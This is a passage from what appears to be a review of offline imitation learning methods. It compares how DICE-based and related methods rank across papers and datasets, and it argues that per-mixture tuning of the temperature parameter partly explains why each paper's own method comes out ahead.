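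The order of methods within a paper often changes with the data as well. Among the methods that use the unlabelled data, DWBC is last on Li and colleagues' replay log and second on their corrupted data. SMODICE scores 107 on Walker2d when the poor data are random and 6 when they come from a half-trained policy. The position of each paper's own method is more stable. ISW-BC, RelaxDICE, ContraDICE, DrilDICE and AdaptDICE all lead on average in their own papers' tests. *Revisiting Distribution Correction Estimation for Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Dataset* (2026) also reports the best results for its own method, ReDICE, on standard robot benchmarks and on a real-world maritime navigation task. Every score above for DWBC, SMODICE, ILID and ReCOIL comes from a paper proposing a competing method.

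Tuning probably explains part of this advantage. ContraDICE uses separate values of $\alpha$ and of a temperature $\beta$ for almost every mixture, while its competitors run from their official code. The temperature sets how sharply the policy prefers high-value actions, and it can determine whether the method works. With a random policy's data on Hopper, ContraDICE scores 8 at $\beta=10$, 20 at 15, 67 at 20 and 94 at 30. With a half-trained policy's data, it scores between 96 and 100 at all four values. Yu and colleagues point out that choosing such settings without running the policy is an unsolved problem, so a project that has only recordings may not find the value that produced the published score.
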